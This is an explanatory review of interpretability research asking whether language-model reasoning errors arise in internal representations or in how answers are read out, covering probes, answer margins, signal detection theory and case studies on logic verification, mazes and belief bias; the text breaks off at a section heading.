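# Do language model reasoning errors come from internal representations or from how answers are read out?

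## What it means for an error to lie in the representation or in the readout

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chat assistants build their answers this way, one fragment at a time. A wrong answer by itself gives little clue to where in the network the error began. The information needed for the right answer may be missing from the model's internal states, or it may be there but get lost on the way to the output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, try to tell these two cases apart. They can do so because anyone who runs an open model can inspect and alter every number in it.

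Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test from simple physical situations. In one, a room is very dry, the goal is to bring it back to normal, and a person uses a humidifier. The model must say whether this is a wise choice, yes or no. Suppose it answers no. Its internal states may not represent that the room is dry, or that a humidifier adds moisture, in which case it could have answered correctly only by luck. Or they may represent both facts, but the last steps of the computation favour "no" so heavily that the facts make no difference.

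The single wrong answer fits both explanations. To help tell them apart, we can add a second question about the same humidifier in a dangerously wet room, where the correct answer is "no". A model that does not use the state of the room gives "yes" the same score both times. A model that is merely biased towards "no" may answer "no" to both questions and still score "yes" higher in the dry room. This bias is common, but detecting it requires looking at the scores behind the answers. Of the 21 models for which Dong and colleagues could estimate it well, 18 answered "yes" less often than the facts warranted.

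### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which several dozen layers then revise in sequence. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

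A hidden state is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one position. A representation is a regular difference, across many hidden states, between inputs that differ in some property. For example, a model represents dryness if its hidden states after "very dry" differ in some regular way from those after "dangerously wet".

Each position in a language model can use information from earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the last position. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that this restricts how information can reach the answer. If a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, the text can influence the answer only through the positions that follow it. A property can therefore be clearly represented at the text's positions but missing from the last position, where the model produces its answer.

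At the end of the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix, which holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each product is a single score, the token's logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For a yes-or-no question only the difference between two logits matters. This difference is the answer margin:

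m = logit(yes) − logit(no) = u · h

Here h is the final hidden state and u is the row for "yes" minus the row for "no". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses this formulation to locate errors. The margin also equals the log odds of "yes" against "no".

A sampling rule then picks the token. When only the two answers are allowed, a rule that always takes the most likely token gives yes whenever m is above zero. A rule that samples according to the probabilities gives yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 50% at a margin of 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. In free text, the model may produce neither word.

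The readout is the model's own computation that turns hidden states into an answer. It includes the output matrix and can include many layers before that, so the border between representation and readout depends on the layer and position a researcher picks. If the middle layers carry a property that the late layers drop, the error is a readout failure when measured from the middle layers, but a lack of information in the representation when measured from the last layer. Researchers therefore need to state the point of measurement when they claim that an error lies in one or the other.

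Neuroscientists and many interpretability researchers say "decoding" when a researcher recovers a property from recorded internal activity, while engineers say it when a model produces tokens from probabilities. Calling the researcher's instrument a "probe" and the model's last step a "sampling rule" avoids this confusion. Laubrock notes in a glossary of such terms that "readout" is ambiguous in the same way, since some authors use it for the researcher's analysis. Here it always means the model's computation.

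### Instruments for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on recorded hidden states. The usual kind is linear: it has one weight for each number in the hidden state plus a constant, and it computes the score

w · h + b

A positive score might mean "dry room" and a negative score "wet room". The researcher collects hidden states for many prompts with known labels, adjusts w and b until the scores sort the prompts correctly, and then tests the probe on prompts not used in training. If the probe does well on those, the property is readable from the hidden states.

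The probe and the answer margin have almost the same form, since both are weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state. The researcher fits the probe's weights to the true values of one property, while the model learns its weights from a large amount of text on many subjects. The two sets of weights need not point in the same direction, so a model can carry information that its answers do not reflect.

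Comparing a probe with a margin requires a common scale, usually the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a random item whose right answer is yes gets a higher score than a random item whose right answer is no, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of threshold between yes and no does not affect it.

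This makes it unfair to compare a probe's AUC with the AUC of a model's yes-or-no verdicts, as is common. A verdict is also a score, but it has only two levels, so it loses any ranking among the yes answers or among the no answers. Its AUC is the average of the accuracy on yes-items and the accuracy on no-items. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that for Qwen2.5 on a set of grade-school maths problems, the AUC was 0.582 for the yes-or-no verdict and 0.873 for the probability of "yes" behind it. A researcher who compared a probe with the verdict would credit the probe with finding information that was already in the output probabilities.

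Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors that represent texts or concepts. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and calculating it requires no training. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers often take a high value to mean that a model treats two concepts as nearly the same.

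The logit lens takes the model's output matrix, which is normally applied only after the last layer, and applies it to the hidden state of an earlier layer (after the usual rescaling). This gives a ranking of tokens for each layer, as if processing had stopped there. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens on character-counting questions to trace where the correct count falls behind other answers. The lens is approximate, as *PatchLens* (2026) cautions. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop in rank by the last layer, and information that later layers use may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens shows only what lies along the output weights, whereas a probe can find a property in any direction.

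### Two concepts and four readouts

These measures can give different results. For example, suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, (10, 1) for concept A and (10, −1) for concept B, and the right answer is yes for A and no for B.

The cosine between the two states is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98. By embedding similarity they are almost the same concept. Yet a probe with weights (0, 1), which looks only at the second number, gives A a score of 1 and B a score of −1 and separates them perfectly. What the model answers depends on its readout weights:

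| Readout weights | Margin for A | Margin for B | Answers | AUC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | yes, yes | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 1) | 3 | 1 | yes, yes | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | yes, no | 1 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | no, yes | 0 |

With weights (1, 0), the model gives A and B the same score, however easily another readout could separate them. With weights (0.2, 1), it also answers yes to both, so the answers alone don't distinguish the two models. But the second model scores A higher than B, so moving its threshold from 0 to 2 makes both answers right, while no threshold would fix the first model. Sampling answers at random would also reveal the difference after enough repetitions, because the second model would answer yes 95% of the time for A and 73% for B. The same two states produce two right answers with weights (0, 1) and two wrong answers with (0, −1).

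The cosine is 0.98 in every row because the first number is large and the same for both concepts. Subtracting the average state, (10, 0), lowers the cosine to −1. Dividing the first number by ten instead changes the states to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first readout weight by ten compensates for this change, so the weights (0.2, 1) become (2, 1) and the margins are still 3 and 1. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that such rescalings change the similarities without changing a model's predictions.

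Real models have something like the oversized first number. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In nine of them, a few directions held an outsized share of the variation. The best alternative measure's rank correlation with the reference labels was higher than cosine's by an average of 0.055 on those nine models and 0.001 on the other ten. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine recovered most of what it had lost. Similarity may well still predict which concepts a model mixes up, such as valid arguments and plausible ones, but a model can answer perfectly even when the cosine between two concepts is 0.98.

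A successful probe is just as uninformative, because the same probe succeeds in all four rows. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe a related problem for psychologists who compare models with people. A model may match human behaviour when researchers ask it questions but not when they measure distances between its internal vectors, or the reverse. They conclude that a claim about such a match applies only to a model as measured by a particular method.

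### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long separated the second row of the table from the first, using signal detection theory. The theory treats a yes-or-no judgment as a comparison between an amount of evidence and a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the evidence for yes-items and no-items lies, in units of its spread. The criterion, written c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of yes-items that get a yes, FA the share of no-items that get a yes, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Then, in the form that Dong and colleagues use:

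d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

A model with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Another with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1 because it is biased toward answering yes. If yes is the correct answer for half the items, the first model scores 84% and the second 74%, though both separate yes-items from no-items equally well.

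Accuracy can fail to show whether an error lies in the representation or in the readout. On a benchmark that tests deciding whether to call an external tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

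A model that answers yes to everything has H = FA = 1, where z is infinite and the formulas break down. Sensitivity can still be computed from the margins, and Laubrock does this using their AUC, as d′ = √2 · z(AUC). A threshold offset shifts all margins to one side of the decision point, as in the second row of the table, where the average margin is 2. This can push accuracy down to chance, but it cannot change the order of the margins, so it cannot change their AUC. A misplaced threshold therefore cannot explain an AUC clearly below 0.5, where d′ is negative.

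*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, both moved the criterion and increased the AUC. One might have expected it to move only the criterion.

### What each account predicts

If the representation is at fault, a probe should fail on the items the model gets wrong, and asking for the answer in another form should not help, because the information is missing. If the readout is at fault, a probe should succeed on those items, and some change downstream of the hidden states, such as a different answer format, a shifted threshold or an altered late layer, should correct the model's answers. Villuri and colleagues refine this by comparing the AUC of the probe with the AUC of the margin to distinguish three cases, in which the threshold is misplaced, the readout misses the information, or the information is absent.

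The predictions concern the items the model gets wrong, and overall accuracy can be misleading about them. A probe that is right 95% of the time and a model that is right 93% of the time may miss mostly the same questions. The probe's accuracy on the model's errors alone can also mislead. If a model always answers no, it errs only where the right answer is yes, so a useless probe that labels everything yes would get all of those items right. The researcher therefore has to set the probe's threshold on other data and also test the probe on items the model answered correctly.

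Different repairs also support different conclusions about where an error lies. Shifting the threshold adds no information about any single item, so if it corrects the answers, the margins must already have ordered the items correctly. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers gives it more computation, which may create information rather than uncover what was already there. Villuri and colleagues found that extended reasoning raised accuracy beyond what any threshold on the original margins could reach, and they suggest that the extra computation created new information.

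Failures are just as hard to interpret. A new answer format can add a difficulty of its own, such as having to map "valid" to "B". A linear probe can also miss information that is in the representation. For example, if the right answer is yes for the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and no for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the yes states from the no states, but their product does.

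### How a strong prior could produce a readout error

A prior is an answer or association that the model favours before it takes the evidence in the prompt into account. In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, the prior and the evidence simply add up:

margin = prior + evidence

Suppose the evidence contributes +2 on yes-items and −2 on no-items, and the prior contributes −5 on both. The margins are then −3 and −7, so the model always answers no. Yes-items still have higher margins than no-items, and a probe would recover the evidence intact. The readout account predicts this pattern, and here the prior causes the threshold offset.

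Such a prior may be only a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing their question to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. A model reluctant to use the tool should then lean toward "yes", while one that merely prefers the word "no" should still lean toward "no". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance was almost entirely a preference for the word. The other 12 remained reluctant to use the tool.

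A researcher can also state a prior in the prompt and measure how far the margins move. If the stated share of yes-items changes from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge shifts every margin by ln 16, or about 2.77. In Laubrock's experiments, models shifted by less than this after pretraining alone. Most shifted by more after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

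Priors that vary from item to item do more damage. Suppose the evidence in a set of questions contradicts common sense. The evidence contributes +1 on yes-items and −1 on no-items, while common sense contributes −3 and +3. The margins are then −2 for yes-items and +2 for no-items, so both signs are wrong, and no single threshold can correct both groups. The resulting answers look the same as those from the readout (0, −1) in the table. On questions where common sense and evidence agree, the same model would have margins of +4 and −4 and make no mistakes.

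Finding that a model relies on a prior explains why it errs, but not whether the error lies in the representation or the readout. The prior may act late, but a familiar association could also suppress the evidence in the early layers, so that it never reaches the hidden states where the answer forms. A probe of those states would then fail, and the error would count as one of representation.

### What a successful probe leaves open

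The readout account depends heavily on probes, and a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as memorising its training examples. To measure this memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. The hidden states don't represent these random labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

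A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the one with random labels. A probe with an additional hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two tasks selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good argument for linear probes, though even the linear probe memorised a lot to reach 71.2% on random labels.

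Control tasks work best for properties of words. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Most questions about reasoning concern properties of that second type, so researchers adapt the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone could not explain their success.

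A probe can also rely on the wording of its training data. Testing it on sentence patterns, or templates, that were absent from training can reveal this, and testing it on material from another source is better still. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes on Gemma 3 4B trained to recognise malicious prompts scored 98.8% on prompts from the datasets they had trained on, but 7.5% on a different collection of malicious prompts.

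Text-only baselines test whether a probe's success could come from the wording of the prompt alone. They are classifiers that use only the words, for instance counts of short word sequences. If one matches the probe, the hidden states may carry no more information than the prompt's vocabulary. That would undermine the claim that the model has computed whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that usable cues reached the hidden states and were not used in the answer, since those cues can come from the wording.

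Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that a property is readable, not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model has been trained, and Belinkov stresses that this step does not involve the model's original task. Belinkov describes work with Ravichander and Hovy that trained models on data where some property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property. In another experiment that Belinkov reviews, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's hidden states. Removing a property that probes had read accurately did not reliably cause a large loss in performance. Some evidence suggests that models do use what probes find. When Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust their model's hidden states, the model got better at matching verbs to subjects in the sentences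 designed to test this.

A causal test decides the matter, because a property can track the answers without producing them. For example, longer prompts might be both harder for the model and easier for a probe to recognise, so the probe's score would rise and fall with the model's errors even though what it detects doesn't cause them. To rule this out, one has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by replacing hidden states from one run with those from another. In the toy example, where the probe is perfectly accurate under both readouts, this means giving B the second number of A. Under the readout (1, 0), the margin stays at 10 and the answer doesn't change. Under (0, 1), the margin goes from −1 to 1 and the answer flips, so the second number is a cause of the answer under that readout.

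Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs, tests the same thing less precisely. In medical triage, it rarely repaired the errors that a probe could detect. Interventions can also mislead, because a changed hidden state may alter the output through a different route than the researcher intended. Laubrock raises this risk about the steering results in that study, which is why the study compares each chosen direction with a hundred control directions.

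## Logical verification: a model that answers yes to everything

Qwen3-0.6B is a small open language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues asked it to check 1,200 logical conclusions, half of which followed from their premises. It answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, and the model's own answer margin did so with an AUC of 0.887. Most of the information the probe recovered had reached the model's output scores, but a strong bias toward "yes" kept it from changing the answer.

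### The task and the probes

The valid conclusions come from a collection of proofs that Zhou and colleagues built for other research. The collection has 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas, which makes 600 sets of premises with a conclusion that follows. Villuri and colleagues paired each valid conclusion with an invalid one that differs by a single change of meaning. The change turns a claim into its opposite in 527 pairs, replaces one entity with another in 46, and swaps parts of the sentence in 27. For example, one valid conclusion states that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, while the invalid version states that the module builds successfully and the application counts as tested.

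A language model wrote these invalid conclusions, so a probe might have learned to recognise that model's writing patterns. To guard against this, the researchers generated another 503 by fixed rules, such as negating the main clause or changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B also answered yes to all of those.

They trained each probe on 29 proof structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until they had tested on every structure. A probe that had only memorised the patterns of particular proofs would fail this test, but the AUC was at least 0.90 on every structure. They used only the training structures to choose which layer to probe, and this led to layer 18 in all 30 rounds. With an ordinary threshold, the probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

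Simpler classifiers did much worse. Word overlap between conclusion and premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a separate text-embedding model gave 0.642. The signal also grows from at most 0.60 in the first few layers to about 0.95 by layer 16, so the probe is not just picking up the words as they enter the model.

### Three diagnoses

The model computes its margin from the last hidden state and its answer from the margin. Neither step can add information about the conclusion, so we can measure how well valid and invalid conclusions separate at each point and look for the drop. When the answers themselves carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons:

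| Diagnosis | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | Expected effect of moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | high | high | corrects most answers |
| Misdirected readout | high | near 0.5 | none, though a new readout of the hidden states would help |
| Absent information | low | low | none |

Probing alone cannot distinguish a threshold offset from a misdirected readout, because the probe succeeds in both cases. The margin alone cannot distinguish a misdirected readout from absent information, where "absent" means only that a linear probe does not find it.

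For Qwen3-0.6B, both AUCs are high, which suggests a threshold offset. The mean margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none of the 1,200 margins was negative. The readout direction was also slightly off, since the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096).

The size of the offset problem can be calculated in advance. Along the model's readout direction, valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart (d′ in signal detection theory). If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, the best threshold is midway between them and classifies Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.86), or about 80.5%, of conclusions correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

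### What repaired the answers

The measured figure was almost the same. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold for the margin on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each of the 30 structures. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, the margin at which the evidence favours neither answer.

Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same 81.0% without any labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. If only one in ten were valid, a threshold at the median would still accept half of them.

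Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, measured on a slightly smaller set that excluded the structures used in the examples. The mean margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by recentring the margins. They also changed the order of the items, which a pure shift would not do. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79.

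With extended reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens, the model reached 90.2% accuracy, close to the probe's 89.8%. However, it may have used the extra computation to work out the answer afresh.

Larger models in the same family had little or no offset to correct:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice of two words | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
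| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free response because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no", and these counted as wrong. Its accuracy on the rest was 93.7%. The missing answers are also a readout failure, but the threshold did not cause them.

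Probes still recovered a little information that the larger models' answers didn't reflect. Qwen3-4B got 82 items wrong, and a probe classified 63.4% of these correctly (about 52), with an AUC of 0.771, which a probe that gave every item the same label could not reach. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, so it also misclassified about 30 items that the model had right.

### Where the preference for "yes" comes from

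Earlier work had described such preferences as label bias, the tendency of a model to favour certain answer labels whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues (2021) had proposed measuring this bias with a content-free input, such as a placeholder, and then correcting the model's scores for it. On the logic task this correction raised accuracy to only 55.9%, and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. The preference for "yes" is a prior in the sense that it ignores whether the conclusion follows, but it evidently depends on having a real argument in the prompt, so it isn't a constant that an empty prompt would reveal.

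The model seems to prefer the word "yes" more than the verdict that a conclusion follows. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, so that "yes" meant that the conclusion did not follow, the model still mostly answered yes. Of its 40 "no" answers, 32 were for invalid conclusions, where "no" was now wrong. Accuracy fell to 38%.

The offset was present before post-training. The pretrained-only version of Qwen3-0.6B had margins 2.6 standard deviations to the yes side, with an AUC of 0.91. The pretrained-only 4B version was almost centred and reached 91.4% accuracy.

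The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families on combinations of three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 of 120 configurations where the labels had a natural meaning, as "yes" and "no" do, accuracy fell as the margins moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the model was.

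Any large offset has this effect on a balanced test, so the small change in the ordering of the items is more informative. Within each model, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. Correcting the threshold reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

Wording can produce a similar lean toward yes in much larger models. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of two people. Its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", without changing the underlying orders. With the new wording, the model answered yes to 78% of the questions, although yes was correct for only half. These results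 include only the model's answers, so they cannot show whether the margins still ordered the items correctly.

In the remaining 30 configurations of the logic task, the labels were arbitrary, for example "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one. The larger models' margins were sometimes reversed in these configurations. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above the valid ones. Changing the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, and the fitted correction left accuracy at about 50%. Reversing the sign of the margin would have given an AUC of 0.97. Information about validity was therefore present in the model and affected its answers, but it was matched to the wrong letters.

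### A similar test with three answers

*When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026), by Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, also concerns models that represent logical validity internally but don't reflect it in their behaviour. Such a mismatch between probe and answers could come from either a threshold offset or a misdirected readout, and distinguishing them requires the scores between the internal representation and the final answer. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) examined those scores on deduction problems whose possible answers were "true", "false" and "unknown".

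They compared a probe with two output scores, the logit of each label where the answer begins and the total log probability of the complete answer string, including the closing tag. On problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, the probe for Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.0% of the time, the label logits 57.4% and the string scores 33.3%, which is chance. The string scores ranked "unknown" highest for 999 of the 1,000 problems.

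Yan and colleagues then added a constant to the score of each answer. Only the differences between scores matter, so they had to fit just two constants for the three answers. They chose these so that each answer would come up about a third of the time on a separate set of unlabelled problems. On one problem whose correct answer was "true", the original scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false" raised their scores to −2.64 and −4.63, which made "true" the highest-scoring answer.

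This raised the 9B model's accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%. On ProofWriter, a benchmark of deductions written in plain English, it rose from 33.4% to 67.8%, and 25 unlabelled problems were enough to get almost the whole gain. When the researchers shuffled the corrected answers among the problems, keeping the same number of "true", "false" and "unknown" answers, accuracy dropped to about chance. Equalising the number of each answer therefore could not produce the gain by itself, and the scores must have contained information about individual problems.

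For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, the correction raised accuracy on the problems with unfamiliar vocabulary only from 33.3% to 38.1%, while a probe reached 66.1%. A threshold offset therefore can't be the main reason for that model's errors, and a misdirected readout looks more likely. Even in the 9B model, the corrected scores were almost 23 points below the probe's. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap between probe and label logits to an output matrix that points in the wrong direction. They may be right, but they measured the gap in accuracy, and an offset would also lower accuracy. Two models from another family, Pythia, showed no reliable gain from the correction on ProofWriter.

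### Checking the proof or judging the sentence

An invalid conclusion may also be implausible. For example, the claim that a carefully tested program does not work sounds doubtful even without the premises. A probe could therefore score well by detecting implausibility, even if the model never checked the arguments.

Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises. The probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817 without premises, and to 0.828 with premises from an unrelated problem. The conclusion alone was therefore enough for about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing. The problem was worst for negated conclusions, where a probe without premises reached 0.933. This casts doubt on the headline result, because negated conclusions make up 88% of the invalid conclusions in the main test.

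Role swaps largely rule out this explanation. They exchange who does what to whom, as in "the server alerts the operator" and "the operator alerts the server", so both versions use the same words and are grammatical. The AUC on these items was 0.915 with premises and 0.592 without them. This is good evidence that the model's states reflect a comparison of the conclusion with its premises, although it comes from only 46 items.

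The comparison covers the probe but not the answer margin, so it is unknown how much of the margin's AUC of 0.887 comes from plausibility. The corrected threshold may have reached 81% partly by letting the model reject conclusions that sounded wrong. People also tend to accept believable conclusions regardless of the argument for them. The finding that a threshold offset kept information out of the answers still holds, but some of that information was probably about whether the conclusion sounded plausible rather than whether the proof was valid.

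A high AUC cannot rule out such a mixture. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to recover whether a restaurant review praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Several probes for Qwen2.5-7B were equally accurate, but editing only the opinion of the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the usual difference between good and bad service. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were independent removed most of this effect. The equivalent for logic would be to train probes on conclusions whose plausibility is unrelated to their validity.

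### Mazes without implausible answers

Villuri and colleagues also built a task that cannot be solved by judging how plausible an answer looks. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model must say whether the ant ends at a given position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone does not show whether it is correct. A probe that received only the candidate position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

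Qwen3-0.6B again answered yes every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, which suggests that the model had barely computed the endpoint. This supports the method, because the probe was trained on 1,600 items and still scored only slightly above chance.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. Villuri and colleagues regard this as a small version of the logic result, with the probe, margin and answer in the same order. But the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, whereas in the logic task it captured most of the readable information. A better threshold would help little here, and the case looks more like a misdirected readout of weak information.

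The threshold explanation fits the results from a larger model better. On the maze task, Qwen3-1.7B had an accuracy of 52.5% and a margin AUC of 0.799, and correcting the threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%. Here the offset hid information that could not have come from the candidate's plausibility.

### Why probes prove less when the model writes freely

In much of the earlier work on hidden knowledge, researchers had models write an answer and then trained probes to predict whether it was correct. Villuri and colleagues tried this with the logic problems, having the models write the conclusions themselves. They compared the probes with an answer-surface baseline, a classifier that uses only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

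The baseline did at least as well as the probes. With answers graded by keyword matching, the baseline's AUC on new problems was 0.870, against 0.856 for the probe. Keyword matching is a poor standard because it partly measures the form of the answer. When two stronger language models graded the answers, the share counted as fully correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these labels, the baseline's AUC for the 4B model was 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. Adding the hidden states to the baseline did not improve it.

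This is because the models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which anyone could see from the text. Even before the model began to write, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe did. The hidden states may contain further information about correctness, but this design cannot show it. In the verification task, the visible answer was always "yes", so the probe could not use it to predict correctness.

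The result doesn't carry over to every probe for truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well wording alone predicts the labels in the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used to find directions that separate true from false statements. On most of them, predictions from wording were close to chance. For instance, a wording-based classifier trained on statements comparing two numbers scored 0.49 when judging Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97.

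## Validity and plausibility: a confusion found in the representation itself

Qwen3-0.6B was biased toward answering "yes" on every argument, and moving one threshold corrected most of its errors. Many other models accept an argument more readily when its conclusion is true in the real world, so a threshold that suits one argument makes errors on another more likely. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) traced this second bias to the hidden states, and it makes the strongest case against blaming such errors on the readout alone.

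### True conclusions and valid arguments

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give two examples in which validity and truth come apart:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
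- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The argument about whales is valid, because anyone who accepts its premises must accept its false conclusion. The argument about roses is invalid even though its conclusion is true, because the same reasoning would make mice flowers, since mice need water too. People often reject arguments like the one about whales and accept arguments like the one about roses. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is one kind of content effect, in which the subject matter of a problem influences a judgment that should depend only on its logical form.

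In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same newly written syllogisms to people and to models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whatever its logic, and most were more sensitive to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. Syllogisms that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models.

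Poddar and colleagues tested 14 later models on 160 syllogisms, and 12 were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The gap was under 2 percentage points for the best models and up to 46.9 for the weakest. But the largest gaps may have little to do with belief. The study counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so most of the arguments where logic and belief agree are invalid (64 of 82), and most of those where they conflict are valid (58 of 78). A model that called every argument incorrect, regardless of its content, would therefore show a gap of 52 points.

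Content effects still occur in 2026. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a contest on separating logic from content, reports a high content effect in Qwen3-4B. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, gave models lists of comparisons, such as countries by population, that followed either the real order or its reverse. The models had to infer a comparison that was not on the list. When they answered directly, they were more accurate on the real order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the reversed lists in 98 of the 110.

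### A vector for each judgment

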